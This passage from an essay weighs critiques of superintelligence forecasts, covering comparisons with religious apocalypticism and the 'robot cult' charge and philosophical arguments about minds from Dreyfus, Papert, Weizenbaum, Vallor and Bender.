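Hedging varies just as much among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei says *Machines of Loving Grace* sketches what the world might look like "if everything goes right". That is more candid than Sam Altman's announcement that "the takeoff has started", but candour about uncertainty does not show whose predicted dates are more accurate.

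Style may be a better guide when comparing claims within a single text. Licklider and Taylor use their grandest language on the last page, where they turn from prices and message processors to happiness and the end of unemployment, and the claims on that page have held up worst. Ford's grander claim also fared worse, since he was right about the aircraft but wrong about complete understanding. When a writer's language becomes grand, the writer has often stopped explaining how the predicted change would happen. This is only a hint, though, because we are judging these cases with hindsight, and Carrico picked his Ford passage almost eighty years after Ford wrote it. A proper test would have readers score many old predictions for the four moves without knowing how they turned out, and then compare the scores with events.

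Carrico would probably say that he never aimed to sort forecasts. When Anissimov asked him in 2007 whether he accepted that molecular manufacturing was possible, he said that it was at least logically possible, then added "So what?" He was interested in the loose argument and the wish fulfilment. A commenter in the same thread asked him for one criticism of singularity predictions "about the world itself" rather than about the people who believed them, but did not get one. Yet he needs at least one such criticism, because his leading charge is that superlative writing is "hyperbolically unrealistic". That charge heads the numbered summary of his case that IEET published that November, in a reply to the transhumanist Giulio Prisco. Whether something is unrealistic depends on the facts, which the rest of his reading cannot supply.

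Calling a forecast a sales pitch does even less to show that it is false. Visitors to General Motors' Futurama exhibition in New York in 1939 went home with a badge that read "I have seen the future". Stockmann points out in *Making norms for uncertain times to come* that the exhibition was not exactly wrong, because it belonged to a campaign to sell Americans on building around the car, and the campaign worked. Similarly, when Taylor told readers in 1968 that a network of computers was coming, he was running the office that would pay for it.

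## Comparing belief in superintelligence with religion

Carrico linked the superlative promises to the attributes of God because the two resembled each other. Several scholars of religion have looked for more evidence by comparing robotics books with ancient apocalypses, surveying hobbyists and attending transhumanist meetings. Most of them ask why people who consider themselves secular describe the arrival of superintelligence in terms familiar from religion, and leave aside whether it will arrive.

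### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci compares popular books by people who worked in the field with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the present world, such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation. His main modern texts are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by Kurzweil. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci finds three features of the ancient texts in the modern ones: alienation in the world as it is, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of living there in purified bodies.

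The ancient writers felt alienated because evil forces made good people suffer, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil feel alienated from bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. In their view, technological evolution guarantees a new world of intelligent machines, as God's plan guaranteed the new kingdom. People would upload their minds and live as software instead of receiving angelic bodies. Moravec thinks future minds could even resurrect the dead by simulating them closely enough. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds that the timetables are similar, since technology provides an earthly paradise before machines supersede biological life, much as Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction.

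All this fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, and Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest". It fits the argument for an intelligence explosion less well, because Good's reasoning doesn't require uploading, immortality or contempt for the body. Hubinger's warning includes an end of the world but no new kingdom after it. Even among the writers Geraci discusses, the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

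Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, also argues that these authors, who mostly reject the God of Judaism and Christianity, use the theme of salvation to give their books cultural authority. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims before, though many of the older faculty had read *Mind Children*. In his survey of robotics hobbyists, 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind. As further signs of influence, he cites Kurzweil's appearance before Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill and Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found and whose first graduate programme drew more than 1,200 applicants for 40 places.

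This evidence shows that people knew the books, but not that the religious themes made them persuasive. The survey recruited hobbyists through websites such as robots.net and recorded what they had read, but not what they believed. Geraci also counts a 2008 special report on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, as a sign of the movement's growing presence, although most of its contributors thought the singularity was far off or impossible. By that standard, even criticism of an idea adds to its authority. He also concedes that Western robotics research mostly does not depend on these promises.

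Geraci's comparison with Japan is more useful because it comes closest to a control group. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories there introduced industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". Geraci argues that people can give robots a religious meaning without expecting machines to rescue them from their bodies. If so, Western religion helped shape the Western story, as did the technology. He admits that the comparison needs considerably more data.

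### Noble's thousand-year history

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble had already made the bolder claim that modern technology and religion had developed together. Scialabba stresses in his review, *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, that Noble meant this "literally and historically", not as a metaphor. The book begins with medieval Christianity and ends with chapters on atomic weapons, space exploration, AI and genetic engineering.

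Early Christians regarded the useful arts as a distraction from spiritual things, or at best as a comfort for fallen humanity. According to Noble, this changed in the early Middle Ages. Benedictine monasteries were adopting watermills, clocks and metal forges, and writers such as Hugh of St Victor began to teach that the mechanical arts could restore humanity's lost likeness to God. Noble traces this hope of recovering Adam's perfection through Francis Bacon, Boyle and Newton to the space programme and the AI laboratories. He concludes that technology has so often failed to meet basic needs because its visionaries were trying to transcend them.

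The religious studies scholar Michael Barnes thinks Noble has the order of events backwards. In a review of *The Religion of Technology* for Metanexus, he points out that the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new ways of making glass came before Joachim of Fiore, the twelfth-century prophet of a coming age of the Spirit. Barnes treats Joachim as Noble's first major case. He suspects that people wanted the technology anyway and found religious reasons for it afterwards, partly because their neighbours might otherwise have accused them of worldliness or magic. He also complains that Noble never says what proportion of engineers had religious motives, even for the space programme, where the case is strongest.

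Barnes is persuasive about the Middle Ages, but AI fits poorly with his conclusion that people in less religious times will not justify technology on religious-sounding grounds. Kurzweil used spiritual language in 1999, when nobody would have suspected him of magic for leaving it out. Noble would say that Kurzweil inherited this language, but Kurzweil may equally have noticed that it sells books.

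### Hope, despair and race

Beth Singler studied living believers. In 2016 she attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, with at most about 60 people and roughly four men for every woman. One speaker urged the audience to use technology to end suffering in all sentient beings, not just write journal articles about it. Singler suggested to the organisers that their search for an ultimate ethical truth sounded rather like talk about God, which they strongly denied. She also read LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84 percent of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views.

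She found hope at the conference and despair on the forum. Geraci and Robinson summarise her argument as saying that both come from anxiety. The hopeful are anxious about the pain and death in the world as it is, while the despairing are anxious about a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Her argument explains why the same circles produce such opposite predictions better than Geraci's account, which centres on salvation. But one conference and one forum cannot show how common such anxiety is among people who expect superintelligence, or whether they are more anxious than other people.

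Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University, objects that Geraci leaves out race. Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, found only two references to race or racism in the works by Geraci that he consulted. He makes two specific complaints:

- Geraci writes about escaping "the human body" as if bodies had no skin colour, although Europeans long used skin colour to decide who counted as fully human.
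- Geraci overlooks Islam as the enemy against which Christian Europe defined itself. Joachim of Fiore identified Saladin as an Antichrist figure, and Columbus, who held Joachim's views, hoped to free Jerusalem.

Ali also suggests that talk of existential risk from AI may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance while others are contesting it. He calls this situation "White Crisis".

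The complaints about Geraci are fair, and he seems to have accepted them. He and Robinson introduced Ali's essay as a "powerful remonstrance", and *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from Geraci's later book published in ThePrint, connects medieval apocalyptic thinking with Europeans' dealings with Muslims. Ali's larger thesis is much harder to assess. He claims only that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism, but he gives no way to measure the contribution. He could, for instance, compare how seriously AI researchers in different countries take the risk, since equal concern in Beijing and California would be hard for him to explain. Instead, he writes that the lens for judging the plausibility of Apocalyptic AI is political and "not philosophical, theological, or scientific", which would leave no way to find out whether the machines are dangerous.

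### The charge of a "robot cult"

Carrico's favourite insult, "cult", is more specific than a comparison with religion because a cult is a kind of organisation. In *Superlative Church* (2007), he wrote that the superlative movements are too much like faiths, with "a few Churches on hand with marginal memberships". He saw plenty of gurus and followers in them, but the structure of the groups worried him more. If a shared forecast holds a group together, a member who doubts the forecast endangers the group, and members start to hear criticism as persecution.

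The transhumanist Giulio Prisco replied by comparing Carrico's "RobotGodphobia" to homophobia, which lent some support to the previous point. Another commenter objected that Carrico had never explained why being like a cult was bad if the group did nothing bad. One of Carrico's supporters answered that all cults encourage followers to give up independent judgement. A critic can test a group against that standard by checking whether anyone may challenge its leader or revise its doctrine, and whether members can easily leave.

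The Panacea Society, an English religious community, is one example of this evidence. Its former premises hosted the 2018 conference where Geraci and Singler spoke. Geraci and Robinson recount that its founder, Mabel Barltrop, and her first followers declared her the divine daughter of God. Members bought houses in Bedford to be near her and the supposed site of the Garden of Eden. The last member died in 2012, having spent most of her life waiting for Jesus to return.

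The evidence about the forecasters is more mixed. In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. On this argument, reading the post put people at risk, even after death, because the superintelligence could torment simulated copies of them. Yudkowsky said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers and banned the topic. A guru might well ban a topic, but so might a worried moderator, and the ban did not stop the idea from spreading far beyond the forum. Members compared the idea to Pascal's wager and to things they had heard in Sunday school.

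On doctrine, Carrico complained that the vision had hardly changed in two decades, with the same visionaries promising the same technologies. A commenter on the blog of the journal The New Atlantis quoted more direct evidence from a piece by the cryonicist Mike Darwin. Darwin accused cryonics organisations, which freeze the dead, of purging people who did not share a utopian view of nanotechnology. But he thought the motive was partly commercial, because the utopian view attracted customers. Transhumanists also did not all follow the same leader. When Yudkowsky challenged critics at The New Atlantis to answer "advanced" transhumanist writers, he named Bostrom, More and himself, among others, and explicitly excluded Kurzweil.

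Membership is now weaker evidence that belief in superintelligence resembles religion. In *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), Carrico wrote that the transhumanist movement materially consisted of its membership organisations. The companies now trying to build superintelligence have employees rather than members. Coxon quit one of these companies but still believed that superintelligence was coming, so a person can evidently keep the belief after leaving the organisation.

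The New Atlantis opposed transhumanism but thought Carrico's cult label ill-advised. Its blogger argued that more transhumanists wanted biological enhancement than wanted robots, that the cult comparison was "not entirely wrong, but mostly", and that repeating the phrase made Carrico sound as insular as his targets. The blogger called the rest of Carrico's post "pretty much spot-on", especially its mockery of people who think that longing for paradise helps to bring it about. A commenter disputed the first point, arguing that nearly all the transhumanists online depended on AI to deliver everything else they hoped for. A cryonicist replied that AI was a delusion, and this disagreement suggests that the group did not have a closed doctrine.

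Other critics still use the word "religion". In *The false religion of transhumanism*, the physicist and neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín writes that an "AI death cult" rules Silicon Valley. Cannon (2024) replies in *A False Account of Transhumanism* that he has heard the same said of every religion large enough to have a critic. Some transhumanists do not regard the comparison with religion as an accusation. *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion* (Jordan, 2006) discusses how one might design such religions.

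### From resemblance to falsehood

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. For example, Noble's history counts Kepler among the scientists who hoped to recover the knowledge that Adam lost, but that hope has no bearing on whether planets move in ellipses, which astronomers can check by observing them. Transhumanists commit the fallacy too. Anissimov once dismissed his opponents as religious people who wanted immortality by magic. The New Atlantis replied that calling an argument religious, or exposing the beliefs underneath it, does not refute it.

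Some recent essays come close to the same mistake. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes six stages that most stories of a coming upheaval share: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in talk about AI, with AI researchers as the divine rescuer, and infers that the warnings "are of less concern in the making of policy". But the prophecy and the utopia come mainly from optimists, while the threat to survival comes mainly from people who think the optimists are wrong. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A real asteroid would fit the pattern at least as well as AI does, and governments would be foolish to ignore it because it resembled a religious story.

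The pattern also fits both sides of the argument over regulation. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) describes how people who fear AGI look for something to hold back the end of the world, such as Yudkowsky's proposed worldwide halt to large training runs. The investor Peter Thiel warns instead that fear of AI could bring about a tyrannical Antichrist, and he names Yudkowsky as a candidate. If resemblance to scripture discredited a position, it would discredit both, although they recommend opposite policies.

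Lindsay, who studies technology and international security, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every area of cognition. His reasons concern what minds are rather than the resemblance to religion, and he borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn". He may well be wrong, but his opponents can test his argument against real machines, which they could not do if he had only called them prophets.

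Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, take a more generous approach based on the philosopher William James, who judged religious experiences by their "fruits, not roots", meaning their effects on a person's life rather than their origin. This avoids the genetic fallacy, but it does not help anyone evaluate a forecast. Horváth and Lovász acknowledge that a hallucination can change somebody's life for the better. A belief in superintelligence might likewise make people kinder even if the predicted date of its arrival is wrong.

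Another argument draws on past predictions. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, and every date that has passed was wrong. This is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who predicts the end of the world, but it is weaker than it looks. If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to add it to the list. Most of the entries also come from religious traditions, and their bad record in interpreting scripture is little evidence of how well engineers can predict machines.

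### Why believers might overrate weak evidence

A better version of the argument is about the believers' judgement. If superintelligence offers people what religion once did, including a purpose, a community and a hope of escaping death, they might find thin evidence convincing because they want the conclusion or because everyone they respect already accepts it. Carrico suggests something like this when he says that believers make one another's beliefs seem more plausible by professing them together. The argument doesn't settle whether the forecast is true, but it gives outsiders a reason to put less weight on the forecasters' confidence.

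Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose you think a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and you know that experts raise the alarm 80 percent of the time when such a danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it is not. If they raise the alarm, your estimate should rise to about 31 percent. Now suppose the experts are also attached to the story, and so raise the alarm 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 60 percent when it is not. Your estimate should then rise to only about 14 percent.

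Your estimate has still gone up. Even if the experts were so attached to the story that they always raised the alarm, your estimate would only fall back to 10 percent. So the religious explanation can be a reason to give believers' testimony no weight, but not to count it as evidence against them, as Thelot's conclusion about policy would require. The explanation also doesn't weaken arguments that outsiders can check for themselves, such as Chalmers's numbered premises. It matters most for figures like Hubinger's 10 percent, which most of the public can only take on trust.

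To support this version, a researcher would have to find that the religious appeal distorts people's estimates. One test would be to ask AI researchers how much they want to live forever, how much they fear death and when they expect superintelligence. The critics would have good evidence if those with the strongest wishes gave earlier dates than equally knowledgeable colleagues. Another test would compare the same people's forecasts on ordinary subjects, such as the price of computer chips, with their forecasts on subjects that promise salvation. Believers who were accurate about chips but consistently too early about immortality would fit this theory. A third would examine what believers do after a prediction fails. Some religious movements have fallen apart, as many of the Millerites did when the world failed to end in 1844, while others have set a new date.

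Neither Geraci nor Singler set out to run such a test, but Singler recorded one small piece of evidence against Carrico's account of the faithful. During her conference, the program AlphaGo was beating the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and one speaker was pleased to have won a bet with another academic about when this would happen. He had made a dated prediction that could have proved wrong, which Carrico's account would not lead us to expect.

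Fearful forecasters are the hardest case for the theory, because the wish to believe in eternal life is easier to understand than a wish to believe that a machine will kill your children. Singler's work suggests that people may find some reassurance in thinking they can see what is coming, even when it is terrible. That is possible, but anyone who counts both hope and dread as signs of faith needs to explain what an unbiased forecaster would sound like.

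## Arguments about what minds and intelligence are

People can believe in superintelligence for bad reasons and still be right, so some critics have attacked the forecasters' idea of intelligence. Some predict that machines will fail at a particular task. Others allow that machines may succeed, but deny that success would amount to understanding or make a machine fit for the job.

The difference determines what a machine's performance can prove. One good summary of a novel would refute a philosopher who says that no computer will ever summarise a novel well, but not one who says that a computer can do so without understanding the novel. John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 is of the second kind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows written rules for matching symbols, and sends out perfect answers in Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer could pass every test of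 Chinese without understanding a word, so passing another test does not count against him. Hubert Dreyfus took a bigger risk by making claims that a machine's performance could refute. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, quote his old opponent Daniel Dennett, who said that Dreyfus, unlike Searle, was "prepared to put his money where his mouth was".

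### Dreyfus and the undefended rook

Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, studying the prospects for thinking machines. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described how early successes in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition each led to confident predictions before researchers ran into unexpected difficulties. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

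Dreyfus's explanation relied on how people play chess. In one experiment, a player thinking aloud remarked that his opponent's rook was undefended, and only then began working through moves and replies. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and noticing the rook "zeroing in". He thought a dim awareness of the whole board, which he called fringe consciousness, had made the rook stand out. He saw no evidence that the player had found it by checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus also described two other abilities. One was telling what is essential in a problem from what is not. The other was tolerating ambiguity, which means deciding what a word or a threat amounts to only as precisely as the situation requires.

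His argument was roughly this:

1. Digital computers can handle only explicit, unambiguous pieces of information.
2. Using a language, recognising varied patterns and playing difficult games all depend on abilities that take in a whole situation without making every part of it explicit.
3. Rules of thumb for shortening a computer's search cannot replace those abilities, because they either throw out good options or leave too many to examine.
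4. So digital computers will make little further progress at such activities.

Dreyfus illustrated the third premise with betting on horses. The horse's age, jockey and past results are usually enough to decide a bet, but one day it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program could never finish checking every fact that might matter, but if it ignored most of them, it would sometimes miss the decisive one.

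Dreyfus predicted failure, and he made the prediction bolder by writing that "the boundary is near". He left open the possibility of an intelligent machine, but expected progress to require a different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

### Four assumptions and a knife

Seven years later, in *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) thought researchers were still so confident because they took four assumptions for granted. The table compares these assumptions with the neural networks behind today's AI, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections instead of following rules a programmer wrote for the task.

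| Assumption | What researchers assumed | Whether a neural network depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain works in discrete steps, with some equivalent of on/off switches | No. The network runs on digital chips, however real neurons work |
| Psychological | The mind operates on pieces of information according to formal rules | No. A network can do a task without doing it the way people do |
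| Epistemological | People can express whatever they understand as logical relations | Only weakly. The network's arithmetic is explicit, but nobody has to write down what a skilled person knows |
| Ontological | The world consists of facts that are each independent of all the others | Only for its input. A language model receives text in separate pieces, but its response to each piece depends on the others |

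Dreyfus had no quarrel with separate pieces as input. He called it "safe enough" to say that a computer could receive a scene as a mosaic of dots. He denied that rules could turn the dots back into something meaningful, and supported this with an argument about context:

1. What a thing signifies depends on its context. A knife signifies one thing at dinner, another in surgery and another in a fight.
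2. A computer that works by rules can recognise a context only by applying a rule to some of its features.
3. Which features matter depends on a wider context, and recognising that takes another rule.
4. So the computer needs an endless series of rules before it can recognise anything.

Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they are always in a situation already. They carry it over from the moment before and adjust it as things happen. They also have bodies and needs, so some things matter to them before they start reasoning.

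In 1965 Dreyfus mentioned the idea that intelligence requires a body but declined to defend it. By 1972 he was ready to defend it. He observed that someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake at first tastes neither and wants to spit it out. Once the drinker thinks of milk, they can taste details such as whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus inferred that people grasp the whole of an object first and fill in its parts afterwards. He thought this kind of anticipation belonged to a body that can move around and handle things, and that it let people do tasks beyond "any heuristically programmed robot", meaning one that searches by rules of thumb.

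The milk example is good evidence that expectations shape what people perceive, but much weaker evidence that only a body can supply those expectations. Dreyfus replied that a computer could at best try one hypothesis after another against fixed data, but he was again describing the programs he knew.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, had already written a furious answer to the 1965 report. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) said he did not mind the report's conclusion, which his maiden Aunt Agatha also believed. He objected to people praising bad arguments because they liked the conclusion. He thought Aunt Agatha was at least honest about her reasons, which were that machines do not love or make jokes.

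Papert complained mainly that Dreyfus would imagine one way of doing a task, see that it failed, and declare the task impossible. For instance, Dreyfus worried that computers would take too long to search enormous lists, as if they had to read a telephone directory from the first page to find a name. Alphabetizing the names solves most of that problem.

Papert also rejected arguments based on how thinking feels. A player's sense of taking in the whole board is weak evidence of what happens in the player's brain, and even weaker evidence of what a machine must do to win. He pointed out that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina.

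Papert's answer to the horse race was simpler. A program that ignores most facts will sometimes lose to a well-informed person, but so will most people at a racetrack. Dreyfus had shown that a computer could not be infallible, but no human is infallible either. This is Papert's most damaging point, because if a computer need not be infallible, the third premise of the 1965 argument shows only that rules of thumb make mistakes.

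Papert was equally scornful of Dreyfus's arithmetic. Dreyfus had put chess and checkers in different classes, partly because he thought a checkers program could explore every possibility "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". If each player has five legal moves at every turn, twenty moves lead to about 95 trillion positions. A computer checking a million positions a second would need three years to choose a move. Checkers programs therefore could not have been succeeding the way Dreyfus thought, and the difference between the games looked more like one of degree.

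In 1967, before writing his reply, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. But Papert did not think winning at chess would show what a machine experienced. He had noticed, "sometimes with great amazement", how easily people went from asking whether a mechanical chess champion was feasible to asking whether it would have an inner life like ours. He asked his readers to resist the temptation to do the same, and did not discuss whether such a machine would have an inner life.

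Papert was wrong about where success would come from, though. He thought intelligence would emerge from a large body of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, and he called people romantic if they expected it to emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves. Developers now start a neural network with random connection strengths and adjust them through training, which is closer to the romantics' plan than to Papert's. He was right that size mattered, and that Dreyfus should not have judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade.

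### Which of Dreyfus's claims depended on written rules

Dreyfus was most clearly wrong about chess. As Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning, he considered three ways a computer might play and rejected each one. Examining every possible line of play was impractical because the mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated the number of possible games at a 1 followed by 120 zeros. Nobody had found a mathematical shortcut for chess like the one computers can use in nim, a game of removing matchsticks from rows. Dreyfus thought that using experts' rules of thumb to decide which moves deserved attention would fail too, because an expert also knows when to break the rules and cannot put that knowledge into further rules. He therefore listed chess as "uncomputable" in practice, while accepting that a computer could play it in principle.

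In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched deeply, but it also stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of them came up, it favoured moves that strong players had made there and that had led to wins. Martin and Williams think Dreyfus missed the possibility that a computer could use experts' know-how in this way, without any expert having to explain it. They see ChatGPT, which learned from what people have written, as a descendant of the same technique.

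They rely too heavily on the human records. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human examples. But AlphaZero supports their larger point, because its skill also came from experience that nobody had turned into rules of thumb.

Dreyfus's claim that researchers would not reproduce expertise by writing down what experts know has therefore held up well. In 1972 he had already allowed for an alternative, noting that a computer could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons and that this would not be a heuristic program. He also left open whether a "child computer" might become intelligent by learning, and said he was arguing only against attempts to program a fully formed intelligence.

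Dreyfus's claim about hardware has not held up, though he deserves credit for stating it clearly enough to be refuted. In 1965 he wrote that significant progress in translation and in recognising varied patterns would have to wait for a machine that was not a digital computer. But neural networks run on digital computers. In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid revisit Dreyfus in light of these systems, which they say can now solve image and text tasks at human level.

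The argument about the body is harder to judge. Chatbots converse well, so good conversation evidently does not require a body. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that chatbots learned from the writing of people who do have bodies. That may explain why chatbots succeed, but Dreyfus did not expect them to. If the defender adds that the words still mean nothing to the chatbot, the argument becomes a claim about understanding rather than a prediction that machines will fail.

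### Weizenbaum's objection to machine judges

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could develop into an automatic form of therapy, which appalled Weizenbaum.

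In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that John McCarthy had once asked him in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum objected to the conclusion that computers should therefore judge:

1. Some decisions, such as a court's sentence or a psychiatrist's judgement, call for one person to understand another, and that understanding comes from having lived a human life.
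2. A computer has not lived one, however good its decisions are.
3. So even when its decision is correct, it reaches that decision on a basis that no one should accept.
4. So people should not give such decisions to computers, even if computers can make them.

Weizenbaum doubted that computers would ever understand people as people do, but his conclusion does not depend on computers failing at anything. He allowed that a computer might reach the right verdict. His claim was about what people owe one another, so correct verdicts could not refute it.

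The machine's performance still affects how much harm the principle does. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 50 people in every 1,000 cases and a machine would wrongly imprison 10. Keeping the human judges would then send 40 more innocent people to prison. Weizenbaum could say that a defendant has a right to an answer from somebody who can be held responsible, and many people would agree. But the more accurate the machine becomes, the stronger the justification for that right has to be.

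### Prisco, Carrico and the meaning of "machine"

Some transhumanists hope to remove the gap between people and computers by moving people into computers. In 2007 Giulio Prisco defended this hope against Carrico's attack on the "superlative" promises. Carrico quoted him at length in the reply that IEET published, and Prisco's reasoning went like this:

1. Nothing is supernatural, so science can in principle analyse everything.
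2. So bodies and minds are machines, which people could in principle understand, copy and improve.
3. A person is the information encoded in their brain, since any other view would be mystical.
4. So people will someday be able to upload a personality to something that lasts longer than a brain.

Prisco expected uploading by the end of this century or during the next. He did not think he would live to see it, so he had signed up for cryonics, reasoning that any finite chance is better than none.

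Carrico replied that the second step follows from the first only with an unstated premise, that anything not supernatural is a machine. A machine is a device that somebody devised, but scientists can study an organism even though nobody devised it. He suspected that Prisco liked the word "machine" because people who think of the body as a device already half believe that an engineer could devise a better one.

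Carrico also objected to the third step. Prisco had not said whether the information he meant was his memories, his dispositions, or whatever it would take to fool an outside observer. And information always exists in some material, so Carrico doubted that it made sense to speak of a self migrating out of its body. He referred readers to related criticisms by the literary scholar Katherine Hayles and by Jaron Lanier.

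Carrico was right about the missing premise, but he did not address a weaker meaning of "machine", which covers anything that works by physical processes, whoever or whatever made it. Chalmers needed only this meaning when he argued that people could in time emulate a brain. Dreyfus had conceded nearly as much in 1965, when he wrote that if the brain obeys physics and chemistry, a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate it. He thought the idea useless in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

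The point about material is weaker than it sounds, because a song also always needs a record, a disc or a throat, yet it can move from one to another. Prisco and Carrico disagree about whether a person is like a song in this respect, and no experiment on an upload's behaviour would settle it. Both could expect a perfect copy of Prisco to remember his childhood and insist that it was Prisco, and Carrico could still say that the original had died.

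### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

When Shannon Vallor was asking a question about "superhuman" AI at a conference, Yoshua Bengio interrupted to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" His question is close to Prisco's second step. Vallor thinks computational theories of mind are mistaken or incomplete, but she regards them as respectable. She was shocked instead that Bengio, at least at first, would not grant that human intelligence goes well beyond the tasks AI tools perform. She concluded that they disagreed about human beings, not about what the models could do.

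Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. "Superhuman" means having human powers to a greater degree, or having them all and more besides. Superman loves, grieves and doubts as well as flying.
2. Researchers apply the word to systems that do better than people at many tasks. OpenAI defines AGI by "most economically valuable work".
3. Being human includes feeling, caring and experiencing the world, which are not tasks and often have no market price.
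4. So a system that wins at tasks is not superhuman, and people who call it that are shrinking the idea of a human being to fit it.

She points out that we do not call aeroplanes or cheetahs superhuman, although both are faster than any person. If outperforming people at one task were enough, Britain's wartime codebreaking computer Colossus would have counted as superhuman in the 1940s.

Vallor accuses OpenAI of changing the meaning of AGI from a machine equivalent to a human mind to one that does profitable work. She is right that a market test is narrow, since it omits most of what people do with their intelligence when nobody is paying them. But Good had already defined machine intelligence by performance in 1965, when he wrote of surpassing people in every intellectual activity, and he didn't mention wages. A definition of machine ability also doesn't have to be a theory of human worth,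 just as people don't think less of weightlifters because a forklift can lift more.

Vallor answers that AI is different because it produces language and images, which people use to express what matters to them. When she tells an audience that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of words, somebody usually replies, in all seriousness, "But so are we." Dreyfus had a similar fear in 1972, when he wrote that people might come to think of themselves as digital devices, and that the real risk was "subintelligent human beings", not superintelligent computers. Both predictions are about people, so evidence about people could refute them. A researcher could follow heavy chatbot users for several years to see whether they came to value their own feelings and judgement less. Vallor's anecdotes from lectures and online forums are a reason to do such a study, not a substitute for it.

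No machine's performance could refute her claim that AI tools are "dark inside". Her claim that they lack moral intelligence is more ambiguous. She may mean that they give bad advice about moral problems, which we can test, or that they do not care what happens to the person they advise, which even excellent advice would not refute.

### Bender on dehumanisation

Emily Bender (2026) argued in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture at the University of Washington on 10 February, that companies and researchers dehumanise people when they build and sell AI. She defines dehumanising as failing to see another human being as fully human, or acting on that failure. Being fully human, on her definition, means having human rights, an inner life and a point of view, and being welcomed as one's full self.

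She applies this to several practices, including software that claims to detect criminality or sexual orientation from a face, and the hiring of data workers whom the client sees only as ID numbers. Her objection to comparing brains with computers is the most philosophical of them:

1. Seeing people as fully human includes recognising their inner lives and their relationships.
2. Those who say that the brain is a computer, or that a language model is like a person, leave these out.
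3. So they dehumanise people, whatever the computer can do.

The second premise is doubtful as a general rule. Chalmers thinks it likely that the brain is a machine, yet he has long argued that conscious experience is real and hard to explain. Bender's argument is stronger for particular cases. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, compared language models to Deafblind people to argue that a mind can form concepts without every sense. His argument depended on Deafblind people understanding the world perfectly well, so he was not denying their humanity. But he was using their disability to make a case for a machine, and Bender understandably found that degrading.

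The lecture also restates Bender's older argument about meaning. A language pairs forms, such as sounds or letters, with meanings. Language models learn to predict strings of text, so they receive only the forms, and she concludes that they learn only patterns in form. People in conversation, she argues, work out meaning together by guessing at each other's intentions and correcting the guesses. For example, a man wondering whether to take an umbrella asks a friend if it is raining, and the friend says yes. He concludes that she thinks he should take it, and she protests that she never said so.

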